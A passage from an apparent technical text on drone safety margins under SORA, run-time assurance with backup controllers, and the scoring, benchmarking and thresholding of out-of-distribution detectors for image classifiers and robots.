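This is the basic rule applied to position. The 7 metres of allowances are the measurement error, v is the rate of change, and t covers detection and decision. Only the action term differs. Braking from 10 m/s takes 1.02 seconds, for which the basic rule would allow 10.2 metres. The true distance is half that because braking reduces the rate of change. The delivery robot cannot slow the rain, so its margin cannot be reduced in the same way.

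Some of these assumptions are cautious. Adding the three errors directly assumes that they all reach their full size in the same direction at the same moment. If the errors were independent, an engineer might take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 4.4 metres instead of 7.

The reaction time of one second is less cautious, because it is short for a person who has to notice a deviation and act on it. Elsewhere in the same guidance, FOCA describes five seconds as standard for a remote pilot to recognise an approaching aircraft and start to avoid it. Using five seconds in this formula would widen the contingency volume from 22.1 to 62.1 metres. Both FOCA and EASA allow less than one second where an automatic geofence triggers the response, so automation can narrow the margin.

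Speed matters even more, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 20 m/s the width is 47.4 metres. A fixed-wing aircraft needs far more room, since it cannot stop and has to turn back. If it crosses the edge head-on, it flies one turning radius further out before it is parallel to the edge. The radius is v² / (g × tan φ), where φ is now the angle of bank. At 30 m/s and a 30-degree bank, the radius is 158.9 metres and the whole contingency volume is 195.9 metres wide.

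FOCA also offers a rule of thumb, ten seconds multiplied by cruising speed, and calls it the conservative approach. The rule gives 100 metres for the multirotor and 300 metres for the fixed-wing aircraft, well above the detailed results. But the width it gives grows in proportion to speed, while a turning radius grows with the square of speed. For a fixed-wing aircraft with the standard allowances, the rule is no longer conservative from about 50 m/s upwards, because the detailed formula gives a larger width.

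### Where the drone comes down

If the contingency manoeuvre fails, the crew ends the flight, and the ground risk buffer must be wide enough to contain the crash. Its width depends mainly on the drone's height above the ground. Under the 1:1 rule, the simplest method, the buffer's width equals that height plus half the drone's width.

The 1:1 rule uses the height of the top of the contingency volume, since the drone may have climbed before the crew cut the power. In EASA's example, the planned flight reaches 100 metres. Adding 1 metre for altimeter error, 7 metres for a one-second climb during the reaction time, and 5.1 metres for the manoeuvre puts the top of the contingency volume at 113.1 metres. For a drone 1.5 metres across, the rule adds half that width, giving a buffer of 113.85 metres.

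For multirotors and helicopters, the operator may instead calculate how far the aircraft would travel sideways as it falls. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from height H takes √(2H/g) seconds, and the aircraft moves sideways at speed v throughout. At 10 m/s from 113.1 metres, the buffer is 48.77 metres wide, less than half the width under the 1:1 rule.

The difference can determine whether a site is usable. Suppose an operator has a fenced field 300 metres across and wants to fit all the zones inside it, measuring inwards from the fence. With the falling-body formula, the buffer and contingency volume take up 71 metres on each side, leaving a strip 158 metres wide for normal flight. With the 1:1 rule, the strip is only 28 metres wide. Lowering the maximum flight height from 100 metres to 30 would widen it to 168 metres under the same rule.

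The 1:1 rule can be the less cautious of the two. For a multirotor that flies at 20 m/s and no higher than 30 metres, the same formulas put the top of the contingency volume at 65 metres. Without air resistance, a drone that lost power at that height would land 73 metres away, beyond the buffer the 1:1 rule provides. Air resistance would shorten that distance, but an operator should still check both figures for fast, low flights.

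The emergency procedure can affect the width of the buffer more than any other input. EASA gives the example of a fixed-wing aircraft that glides 20 metres forward for every metre it descends. If the crew switches off the engine at 149.5 metres and does nothing else, the aircraft may glide for 2,990 metres. If the system also locks the control surfaces in a position that prevents gliding, EASA accepts the 1:1 rule and a buffer of 151 metres. A parachute reduces the force of the impact, but the aircraft drifts with the wind. With a descent rate of 5 m/s and a wind of 10 m/s (invented figures), it would drift 2 metres for every metre it descends.

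JARUS and EASA advise crews to start emergency procedures as soon as the drone reaches the outer edge of the contingency volume, but neither the 1:1 rule nor the falling-body formula includes a reaction time. A drone at 10 m/s moves another 10 metres for every second of delay. The 1:1 buffer in EASA's example has room for this extra distance, but the narrower one does not. The UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, in the version before an amendment due in October 2026, avoids the problem by requiring the crew to act before the drone crosses the edge.

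### An aircraft that did not fit the formulas

The standard formulas contain assumptions about the aircraft that may be wrong. In July 2023 the German company flyXdrive photographed farmland across the state of Saxony with a tilt-wing drone, which takes off vertically and then tilts its wing forward to fly like an aeroplane. The permitted area covered about 18,000 square kilometres, and the flights totalled more than 10,000 kilometres. *Operational Permit*, a 2024 conference paper by Baader, Müller and colleagues, explains how they adapted the margins that the German aviation authority recommends.

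Three assumptions in the German guidance were changed for the tilt-wing aircraft. The guidance assumes thrust of twice the aircraft's weight, but the tilt-wing's thrust is only about 1.5 times its weight. The guidance allows a bank of 30 degrees in turns, while the tilt-wing can reach 40. It assumes a climb at 45 degrees, but the tilt-wing climbs fastest at 32.

Some of the changes widen the margin and others narrow it. Baader and colleagues regard the correction as mandatory if an aircraft needs more room than the guidance assumes. If it needs less, the correction is in the operator's interest, because a narrower margin leaves more space for the flight.

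With less thrust, the drone needs longer to brake when hovering or flying slowly. The braking distance becomes v² / (R × g × tan φ), where R is the ratio of thrust to weight, and this matches the standard formula when R is 2. The braking distance from 10 m/s is 5.1 metres with R at 2 and a tilt of 45 degrees, but 8.1 metres with R at 1.5 and a tilt of 40 degrees.

The equation in the conference paper has an extra factor of 3 in the numerator, apparently a misprint. With the 3, the equation does not reduce to the standard one when R is 2, and braking would take more room than turning, whereas Baader and colleagues describe the distances for fixed-wing flight as larger. However, their published clearance of 320 metres for fast flight is easier to reproduce with the 3, so they may have used it. If they did, their margin was wider than necessary.

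In fixed-wing flight, the other two changes both reduce the margin the tilt-wing needs. At 25 m/s, banking at 40 degrees instead of 30 shortens the turning radius from 110 to 76 metres. The shallower climb lowers the top of the contingency volume by about 14 metres, which also narrows the ground risk buffer under the 1:1 rule.

Baader and colleagues then defined three overlapping volumes with different limits on speed and height. In the first, the drone could fly at 25 m/s and up to 110 metres high, and the edge of the flight geography had to be about 320 metres from any populated area. In the second, a lower speed and a ceiling of 60 metres reduced the distance to about 160 metres. In the third, the drone flew slowly enough for its rotors to carry it, and the distance fell to about 80 metres. The drone could photograph fields close to a village, but only by slowing down, which used more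 energy and shortened its range.

### States from which the system can recover

With these three volumes, the margin changes in steps as speed changes. Engineers can use reachability analysis to vary the margin continuously with everything that affects recovery. They describe the machine's condition at any moment as a state, a list of numbers such as position, speed and heading, and compute which states the machine could reach from there.

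The analysis needs a backup controller, a simple program whose only purpose is to bring the machine to safety. A state is recoverable if the backup controller can keep the machine safe from that state onward, despite any disturbances within assumed limits. The recoverable set consists of all such states.

The state of a drone flying straight at a line it must not cross can be described by its distance d from the line and its speed v towards it. If the backup controller brakes at 45 degrees, the recoverable set contains every state in which d is at least v² / (2g). At 15 metres from the line, a drone flying at 10 m/s can recover because it can stop in 5.1 metres. A drone flying at 20 m/s needs 20.4 metres, so it will cross the line even though it is still on the permitted side. A monitor that checked only position would treat the two drones alike.

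The backup controller has to take over before the drone reaches the edge of this set. Suppose the monitor checks the state every tenth of a second, and a faulty main controller accelerates the drone towards the line at the same rate as it can brake. A drone at 10 m/s would cover 1.05 metres before the next check and reach almost 11 m/s. It would then need 6.15 metres to stop. The switch must therefore happen at least 7.2 metres from the line instead of 5.1, plus the positioning error. If the monitor checked only once a second, the distance would be 34.9 metres.

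The corresponding terms in SORA, reaction and braking, come to just 15.1 metres for a one-second delay, because the method assumes that the drone is at its maximum speed and cannot accelerate further. That assumption holds only if the speed limit still works after the fault. FOCA lets operators calculate with the top speed of a particular flight mode, provided that the limit is hard-coded.

In general, the main controller may stay in charge only while every state it could reach before the next check is recoverable. If the machine starts in a recoverable state and follows this rule at every check, it will always be in a recoverable state when the backup takes over.

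The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, uses this arrangement. It combines a capable but complicated main controller, a simple backup that engineers can analyse thoroughly, and a switch that chooses between them. Aviation engineers usually call the general approach run-time assurance. It suits systems with machine learning because the safety argument does not depend on the main controller. If a neural network designed for efficient flight makes a mistake while flying the drone, the switch hands control to the backup in time.

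The argument depends on the switch, the backup and the state measurements. If a motor fails, the drone may no longer be able to brake at 45 degrees, and its recoverable set shrinks at once. SORA's zones offer some protection because they provide two successive backups. The contingency manoeuvre should keep the drone inside the operational volume, and if it fails, flight termination should keep the crash inside the ground risk buffer.

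For flights near crowds or other sensitive places, FOCA requires the chance of leaving the operational volume to be below 1 in 10,000 per flight hour. It assumes 1 in 100 for an off-the-shelf drone unless the operator has better data. It also requires that no single failure can take the drone beyond the ground risk buffer. Operators usually meet these requirements with a tether or a separate termination system, whose trigger must be independent of the autopilot.

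The recoverable set is easy to calculate for braking in a straight line, but much harder for a whole aircraft. A standard method divides each variable into steps and examines every combination. With six variables and 100 steps for each, that is a trillion combinations. Engineers therefore often settle for an approximation, which must lie entirely inside the true set so that it includes no states from which the machine cannot recover. If the approximation is too small, the backup takes over more often than necessary.

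### Conditions without a scale

All these calculations need a quantity with a unit, a value at which the system is no longer safe, and a limit on how fast the quantity can change. Distance in metres and rainfall in millimetres meet these requirements reasonably well. One of JARUS's safety objectives is that the environmental conditions for safe operation should be "defined, measurable and adhered to".

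The margin is harder to set for the farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow, because there is no agreed measure of how far sleet is from rain. Its designers could use air temperature instead, which can be measured and usually changes slowly. They would have to show that the air always reaches their chosen temperature before snow starts, but they could then calculate a margin in degrees.

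A slightly unfamiliar image offers no such substitute. An OOD detector produces a score, but the scale is specific to that detector, and another detector might rank the same images in a different order. Doubling the score does not mean the image is twice as far from the training data or twice as dangerous. The value of L is also unknown, because a model may perform well on an image with a high score and fail on one with a low score.

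The rate of change causes even more trouble. A car's camera may record 30 images a second, and one image can be ordinary and the next completely unfamiliar, as when a person in a carnival costume steps out from behind a van. If the detector's score runs from 0 to 1, it can cross the whole scale in a thirtieth of a second, a rate of 30 per second. For a car that needs one second to respond, the basic rule then gives a margin of 30, which is 30 times the length of the scale.

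Designers can still apply the rule to the physical problem of stopping. The car needs a certain distance to stop, whatever the image shows, and it can drive slowly enough to stop within the space available. But it will brake for the person in the costume only if some part of the system detects an obstacle or raises an alarm.

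## How a model's unfamiliar inputs are detected

Researchers have proposed dozens of scores for OOD detectors, most of them for image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

Many scores reuse numbers that the classifier calculates anyway. A classifier first converts an image into a list of perhaps 500 numbers, called features, which respond to patterns such as a curve or a wheel. For each class it then forms a weighted sum of the features, called the logit of that class. Finally, the softmax function converts the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

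pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + …)

A detector can compute its score from the model's probabilities, logits or features, or from the input image, and each choice misses different kinds of unfamiliar input.

### How to grade a detector

Researchers test a detector on a mixture of normal images, which resemble the training data, and OOD images from another dataset. The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD images the detector flags against the share of normal images it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the detector rates a random OOD image as more unusual than a random normal one, so a detector with an AUROC of 84% puts 16% of such pairs in the wrong order. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector has 100%.

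AUROC does not depend on how rare OOD inputs are. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) therefore also reports AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. This curve plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of OOD images detected. Random guessing gives an AUPR about equal to the share of OOD images in the test, so the same AUPR can be good in one test and poor in another.

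A third measure, FPR95, is calculated at one strict threshold, but papers define it in two opposite ways. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) sets the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of OOD images, and reports the share of normal images that are also flagged. Many other papers set it so that 95% of normal images pass, and report the share of OOD images that also pass. An FPR95 of 30% can therefore mean that a delivery robot would stop at 30% of ordinary scenes, or that it would drive on through 30% of unfamiliar ones. Clearer names would be the false-alarm rate at 95% detection and the miss rate at 5% false alarms.

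### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest score is the classifier's highest class probability, known as the maximum softmax probability. The detector raises an alarm when it is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks. The AUROC was 95% when the OOD images were photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes.

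The probabilities themselves are badly misleading. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. This score still distinguished noise from digits fairly well, with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually scored even higher. The score can rank images by familiarity, but a value of 0.91 does not mean the network has a 91% chance of being right.

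Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Suppose a traffic sign classifier with three classes gives image A the logits 5, 1 and 0, and image B the logits 2, −2 and −3. The evidence for every class is weaker by 3 in image B. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same for both images, so the top probability is 0.976 in each case and no threshold on it can separate them.

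The logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, or log-sum-exp, keeps the missing information:

Image A: ln(e⁵ + e¹ + e⁰) = 5.02

Image B: ln(e² + e⁻² + e⁻³) = 2.02

A threshold of 3.5 would flag image B and let image A pass. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use this quantity with a minus sign and call it the energy:

E(x) = −T × ln(exp(f₁/T) + exp(f₂/T) + …)

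T is a constant called the temperature, usually set to 1. A high energy triggers the alarm. In one real example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their log-sum-exp values were 11.19 and 7.11.

Averaged over six collections of OOD images, energy cut the miss rate at 5% false alarms from 51% with softmax to 33%, without retraining. The improvement over all thresholds was much smaller. Average AUROC rose from 90.9% to 91.9%, and softmax had the better AUROC on two of the six collections.

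Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar images, so that energy follows how probable an image is. But the usual training objective depends only on the softmax probabilities, and adding 3 to every logit for an image lowers its energy by 3 without changing those probabilities. Training therefore does not have to give familiar images low energy, although in practice it usually does.

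### Distances between features

In 2018, two years before the energy score, researchers had already moved from the output to the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the features of each class as a bell-shaped cloud. Each cloud has its own centre μ, and all have the same shape, which a covariance matrix Σ describes. The score of an image with features z is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest centre:

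D(x) = the smallest value of (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) over all classes

The matrix rescales each feature by how much it normally varies. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a difference of 5 adds 25 to the score for the first but only 0.25 for the second. If the clouds are bell-shaped, a large distance means that the features are improbable for every class.

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a version of the Mahalanobis score that ignores the classes works about as well as one that uses them. This suggests that the score does not depend on the classifier's confidence, so it may catch images that softmax misses.

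With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the OOD images, softmax missed 67.5% of the OOD images at a 5% false alarm rate, and the plain Mahalanobis distance missed 45.5%. Lee and colleagues cut the miss rate to 3.6% by combining distances from several layers of the network and slightly altering each image before scoring it. These two additions, which need tuning, produced most of the improvement.

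The bell-shaped clouds are also doubtful. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the features of each class and found that they were not normally distributed. Their own score makes no assumption about shape. It stores the features of the training images, scales each list to length 1, and measures the distance from a new image to its k-th nearest neighbour:

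r(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

With k set to 50 for CIFAR-10, the detector flags an image if its fiftieth-closest training image is too far away. This prevents a single odd training image from making a strange input look familiar.

On the same CIFAR-10 network, nearest-neighbour distance missed an average of 29% of OOD images at a 5% false alarm rate. Mahalanobis distance and energy each missed 38%, and softmax missed 58%. Results varied widely between image sets. Mahalanobis distance missed only 9% of the house numbers but 84% of the scene photographs from Places365, while nearest-neighbour distance missed 28% of the house numbers and 48% of the scenes. An engineer who tested only on house numbers would therefore have chosen Mahalanobis distance, the worse detector for scenes such as streets.

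Nearest-neighbour distance needs features that keep the classes compact and well apart. When Sun and colleagues used a training method that pulls images of the same class together, the average miss rate fell to 11%. The detector still missed 39% of images from CIFAR-100, a related collection with classes such as pickup trucks, which closely resemble CIFAR-10's cars and trucks.

### Likelihood and reconstruction

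Another approach is to model the probability of each image directly, without a classifier. Some generative models, which can produce new images similar to their training data, also calculate a likelihood p(x) for any image. In principle, an image with a low likelihood should be OOD.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a generative model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to images like those it was trained on. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits, while house numbers, a kind of image absent from the training data, averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour channel of each pixel, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image.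 Two other types of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five separately trained Glow models did not help.

A model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs can assign a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photographs because the house numbers vary less. Both sets have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house numbers have a smaller spread, so they lie near the middle of the distribution that the model has learned. A bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 shows the effect. Its log-density at x is a constant minus x²/2, so the average log-density of data with mean 0 and variance s² is the same constant minus s²/2. Data like the training data have a variance of 1, so their average is the constant minus 0.5. Unfamiliar data with a variance of 0.5 have a higher average, the constant minus 0.25.

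Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar result for a simplified version of Glow, which held for any setting of the model's parameters. As the explanation predicts, they could raise an image's likelihood by making it greyer, and images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all. Fog also makes images greyer, so a vehicle's likelihood detector might rate a foggy road as more normal than a clear one.

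Such models never generate house numbers, even though they rate them as so likely. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains this puzzle by distinguishing density from probability. Suppose a model spreads 99.9% of its probability evenly over a metre and the remaining 0.1% over a tenth of a millimetre. The density on the tiny stretch is ten times higher, yet only one sample in a thousand comes from there. Simple images may occupy a similarly thin region because they can vary in fewer independent ways. The paper's method therefore accepts an image as normal only if its likelihood is high and the region around it also allows variation in many independent directions. The method matched or beat the best detectors that used the same generative models.

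A reconstruction detector uses a network to compress an image and rebuild it, and doesn't need to calculate likelihood. The score is the difference between the original x and the copy x′, usually the average of (x − x′)² over all pixels. A network trained only on certain scenes should rebuild others badly, which gives them high scores. But a smooth, simple image has little detail to get wrong, so it may score low even if it is unfamiliar.

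### Training on sample outliers

None of the scores so far requires any example of an OOD input. Outlier exposure, the method that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, supplies some. They took classifiers that had already learned their task and trained them further on a mixture of normal images and a large, varied collection of other pictures. The training minimises

−ln p_y(x) + λ × H(x′)

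averaged over the images. The first term rewards a high probability for the correct class y of a normal image x. H(x′) is the average of −ln pᵢ(x′) over all the classes, and it is lowest when an outlier x′ gets the same probability for every class. With ten classes, the ideal top probability for an outlier is 0.1. The weight λ was 0.5 for images.

After extra training on example outliers, the detector uses the ordinary softmax score. For CIFAR-10, this training cut the false-alarm rate at 95% detection from 35% to 9.5%. It also improved detection of kinds of out-of-distribution image that were missing from the extra training. For example, a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers learned to flag emojis and letters of the alphabet.

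The variety of the outliers used in training matters a great deal. A classifier trained with noise-distorted images as outliers memorised the noise pattern and detected other OOD images no better than before. For CIFAR-100, even the varied collection left the false-alarm rate at 38.5%. Engineers can collect thousands of outliers for a delivery robot, but they choose them in advance, and the robot may still encounter something that resembles none of them.

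Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to energy by pushing the energies of normal images and outliers apart during training. On CIFAR-10, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%, their method missed an average of 3.3% of unfamiliar images, compared with 8.5% for ordinary outlier exposure.

### Scores from images and text

Since 2021, vision-language models have made it possible to build a detector without training it on the task. CLIP, the best-known example, learned from 400 million pictures with captions. It converts a picture and a sentence into two vectors (lists of numbers) that point in similar directions if the sentence fits the picture.

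Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, write a sentence for each class, such as "this is a photo of a dog". They then calculate the cosine similarity sᵢ between the picture and each sentence, and apply softmax:

score = the largest value of exp(sᵢ/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + …)

The temperature τ is 1, and a low score triggers the alarm. Softmax hurt the ordinary classifier, but it helps here because it lowers the score when a picture's best match does not stand out. Ming and colleagues found that OOD pictures tend to be about equally similar to every sentence. Suppose one picture has similarities of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.14 to three sentences, and another has 0.25, 0.23 and 0.23 (invented figures). Their best matches are equally good, but softmax gives 0.357 for the first picture and 0.338 for the second.

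When the classes were car models, the detector missed only 0.08% of pictures of plants, scenes and textures, with a false alarm rate of 5%. With 100 varied classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it missed 33%. A longer and more varied list of classes makes it more likely that the sentence for one of them will partly match an unfamiliar picture.

"Out of distribution" (OOD) has a different meaning in this approach. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) explains that an image is OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has listed, regardless of CLIP's training data. Such a detector should therefore accept an image of a stop sign at night, even if the car's own sign reader was trained only on daytime images and cannot read it. The score may help to find a new kind of sign, but it is less suited to detecting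 that the car's camera images have become too dark.

Newer versions also compare the picture with labels outside the list. In *Vision Also You Need* (2026), for example, a language model that can process images proposes such labels, and the system picks the one least like the known classes.

### The absence of familiar features

Different scores, such as softmax and energy, often fail on the same images. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) suggest that this happens because detectors that use a classifier's logits respond mainly to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A network learns features that distinguish its training classes. An object from another class activates fewer of these features, so all the logits are lower. This would also explain why the energy score works even though the training objective does not require it to.

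In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images from those six classes activated about ten features above a chosen level, and images from the other four activated about six.

To find out which features mattered, they trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, trains and boats, and tested it on seven others, such as cats and buses. To identify the features that depend on the object, they blurred the object in each familiar image, but not the background, and recorded which features changed. They then calculated how much each type of feature lowered the top logit in 857 images of new objects. In the image with the strongest novelty signal, the loss of features that normally count in favour of a class lowered the logit by 6.2, while all other types of feature together accounted for 1.3. Across all the images, the missing familiar features explained nearly all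 the variation in the score.

Dietterich and Guyer also tested the hypothesis by obscuring familiar objects, which should look new to a detector that responds to missing features. When they compared blurred familiar objects with clear new ones, the AUROC fell from 67% to 54%, little better than guessing. A dog half hidden behind a parked car could therefore cause a false alarm.

Mahalanobis distance should be poor at detecting new classes, since it does not single out the features relevant to each class. On five tests its AUROC ranged from 45% to 63%, while the highest logit alone scored between 73% and 88%. Training on more kinds of object should improve detection by producing more specialised features. When the network was trained on 80 additional classes along with its original ten, the AUROC for new classes rose from 76% to 89%.

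For a vehicle, the most serious consequence is that the detector can miss a new object in an ordinary scene. If a street contains a familiar car and an unfamiliar machine, the car activates all the usual features, so the top logit is high and the score is normal even though the machine is in the road. Dietterich and Guyer describe this failure and suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately. That can work only if the object finder detects the machine. Koopman's pedestrian with a hand on the stop-sign pole would presumably pass even this check, because both the person and the sign are familiar.

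A detector can also score each part of an image separately. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) applies nearest-neighbour distance to a segmentation network, which assigns a class to each pixel. It compares the features at each location with stored features from the training images and averages the distances to the closest ones. A strange object can then get a high score even if the rest of the street is ordinary.

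### Near and far inputs

By 2026 most of these scores had become baselines. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares more than 20 methods, including maximum softmax probability, energy, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance. Like most recent papers, it uses OpenOOD, a standard set of tests that separates near from far OOD images.

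The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) calls OOD images near if they show unfamiliar classes that resemble the known ones, and far if they differ greatly in content or type. If the normal data are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is near and handwritten digits are far. The difference already appeared in 2016, when Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a program that had learned to label parts of speech in newspaper text. Using the softmax score to detect OOD text gave an AUROC of 80% for tweets but only 61% for blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

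Current detectors have nearly solved some far tests and still struggle with near ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports these AUROC values for a detector based on CLIP:

| Normal images | Near OOD images | AUROC | Far OOD images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes) | NINCO, hand-picked difficult images | 84.2% | Textures | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 84.2% | Handwritten digits | 99.97% |
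| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.8% | Handwritten digits | 100% |

FPR95 was 61% on the difficult NINCO images. Under either definition of FPR95, a detector that limits one error rate (false alarms or missed unfamiliar inputs) to 5% has a rate of 61% for the other. A delivery robot with such a detector would either stop at most ordinary scenes or drive on through most unfamiliar ones.

Part of the gap between near and far OOD images on ImageNet exists by definition. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that OpenOOD sorts ImageNet's OOD images into near and far by how hard they are to detect, because ImageNet's classes are so varied. The CIFAR results are better evidence that near images are harder to detect, since that split is based on what the images show.

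A method's results on far images don't reliably predict its results on near ones. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) presents a method that was trained on only 50,000 ImageNet images and beat every other method in its comparison on far images. On near images, classifiers trained on all 1.2 million usually did better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) measures the distance from an image to one that the classifier would label differently. With 200 ImageNet classes as the normal data, this approach reached an AUROC of 99.6% on OpenImage-O, which is usually counted as far, while the next best method reached 91.7%.

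Gains on near-OOD images have been smaller. *RankOOD* (2025) improved on the strongest earlier method on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, by half a percentage point of AUROC. Its 4.3% reduction in FPR95 was more useful.

Some older methods have done badly on newer tests. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that, with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the multi-layer version of Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 66% on far images and only 47%, worse than guessing, on near images. In 2018, Lee and colleagues reported 99% for their full method, but they used tuned settings and an easier task, telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers.

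Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, writes that large, broadly trained vision models have greatly improved anomaly detection, but that no method is guaranteed to detect every novel input. The results on near images are consistent with both statements.

Near inputs matter most for a buffer zone, because a system that drifts slightly outside its ODD will mostly encounter things that resemble its training data. New classes that resemble known ones are particularly dangerous because a classifier tends to mistake them for the known ones with high confidence, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap". For example, a car might classify a new type of electric scooter as a bicycle, and would then predict its speed wrongly without raising an alarm.

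The "near" test sets contain new classes, which is a semantic shift, whereas crossing the declared boundary can leave the classes unchanged. When rain increases from 4 to 5 millimetres an hour, the robot's camera records the same people and kerbs through a wetter lens, which is a covariate shift. A detector's AUROC on CIFAR-100 is weak evidence of whether it would respond to that extra millimetre. To find out, engineers would have to record or simulate images at 3, 4, 5 and 6 millimetres an hour and check how the detector's score changes.

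### Camera streams and robot control

A vehicle receives a stream of images, so a detector can combine several before classifying the input as in or out of distribution. *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (Sämann and Gross, 2023) tested this with a reconstruction score on simulated driving scenes.

One detector was built on a segmentation network that labels every pixel of a street scene. After training, the network was frozen and given a second output branch that rebuilds the camera image from the network's features. Because the network was frozen, adding the detector could not make the labels worse. The features contain a third as many numbers as the original image, so the branch cannot just copy the image.

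The training images, 2,392 in all, came from two simulated drives at dawn. The researchers then tested the detector on two other drives. They counted 1,775 dawn images as normal and 13,921 images from other seasons, times of day and weather as OOD, including fog, rain, night and ordinary summer scenes. The score was the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which is higher when the reconstruction is better:

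PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 / mean squared error)

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 20 decibels corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 per pixel, and 13 decibels to about 0.22.

Most normal images scored between 18 and 22 decibels and most OOD images between 13 and 20, so no threshold could cleanly separate individual images. Sämann and Gross averaged the scores over runs of 50 images, which reduced the effect of unusual images and separated the two groups completely.

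The perfect result rests on limited normal data. The 1,775 normal images make only 35 separate runs of 50. Even if the runs were independent, 35 successes would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 8%, and the evidence is weaker than that because the runs come from just two drives. The normal data also covered only one lighting condition. A real ODD would include most of the conditions that counted as OOD here, so normal scores would probably span a wider range.

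Averaging also takes time. The simulated camera recorded five images a second, so 50 images took ten seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres. Sämann and Gross expect a faster camera to shorten this time, although successive images would then be more alike and each would add less information. Averaging over ten seconds may be acceptable for detecting nightfall or gathering fog, but it is useless for detecting a person in a carnival costume who is visible for one second. Only five of the 50 images would show the person, and even if each scored 5 decibels lower than usual, the average would fall by only half a decibel.

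The experiment also compared the reconstruction score with the accuracy of the pixel labels. Accuracy was far lower on the OOD images as a group, so an alarm would have been justified. Within that group, however, images with better reconstructions tended to have slightly less accurate labels. The car could therefore use the score to detect that it had left familiar conditions, but not to estimate how badly its perception was failing.

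Softmax and energy scores are harder to use for robot control. A vision-language-action policy is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs the robot's movements. Some policies choose each movement from a fixed set of codes, so they have logits from which these scores can be calculated. But a low top probability may only mean that several movements are equally good, as when the robot can pass a box on either side. Policies that output continuous movements have no such logits. A detector can still use distances between their internal features, if those features change when the situation becomes unfamiliar.

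Each input may be familiar while the combination is new. A robot may have been trained with cups and with drawers but never with an instruction to put a cup in a drawer, and a detector that checks only the image would not flag anything unusual. Hodge and colleagues therefore argue that OOD detection has to work at several levels, including interactions between agents and how a situation develops over time.

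A robot can also create its own unfamiliar inputs. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left, the next image shows the cup at an angle that was rare in training. The policy's next movement may then be slightly worse, and the image after that even less familiar. Each step may be too small to look alarming, so a detector that scores each image separately may not respond until the cup is tipping over.

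## Setting the alarm threshold, for single inputs and for streams

A detector raises an alarm only when its score passes a threshold that engineers have to set. A threshold that looks strict for one image may be far too loose for a camera that records thousands of images an hour.

### A known false-alarm rate

The simplest method needs only normal data that the developers kept out of training. Suppose they run the detector on 999 such images from the delivery robot's camera, sort the scores, and set the threshold at the tenth highest. About 1% of normal images should then score above it. Using training images instead would set the threshold too low, because the detector tends to score them as more familiar than other normal images.

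Conformal anomaly detection gives this procedure an exact guarantee. It compares a new image with the held-out images, known as the calibration set, and calculates a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

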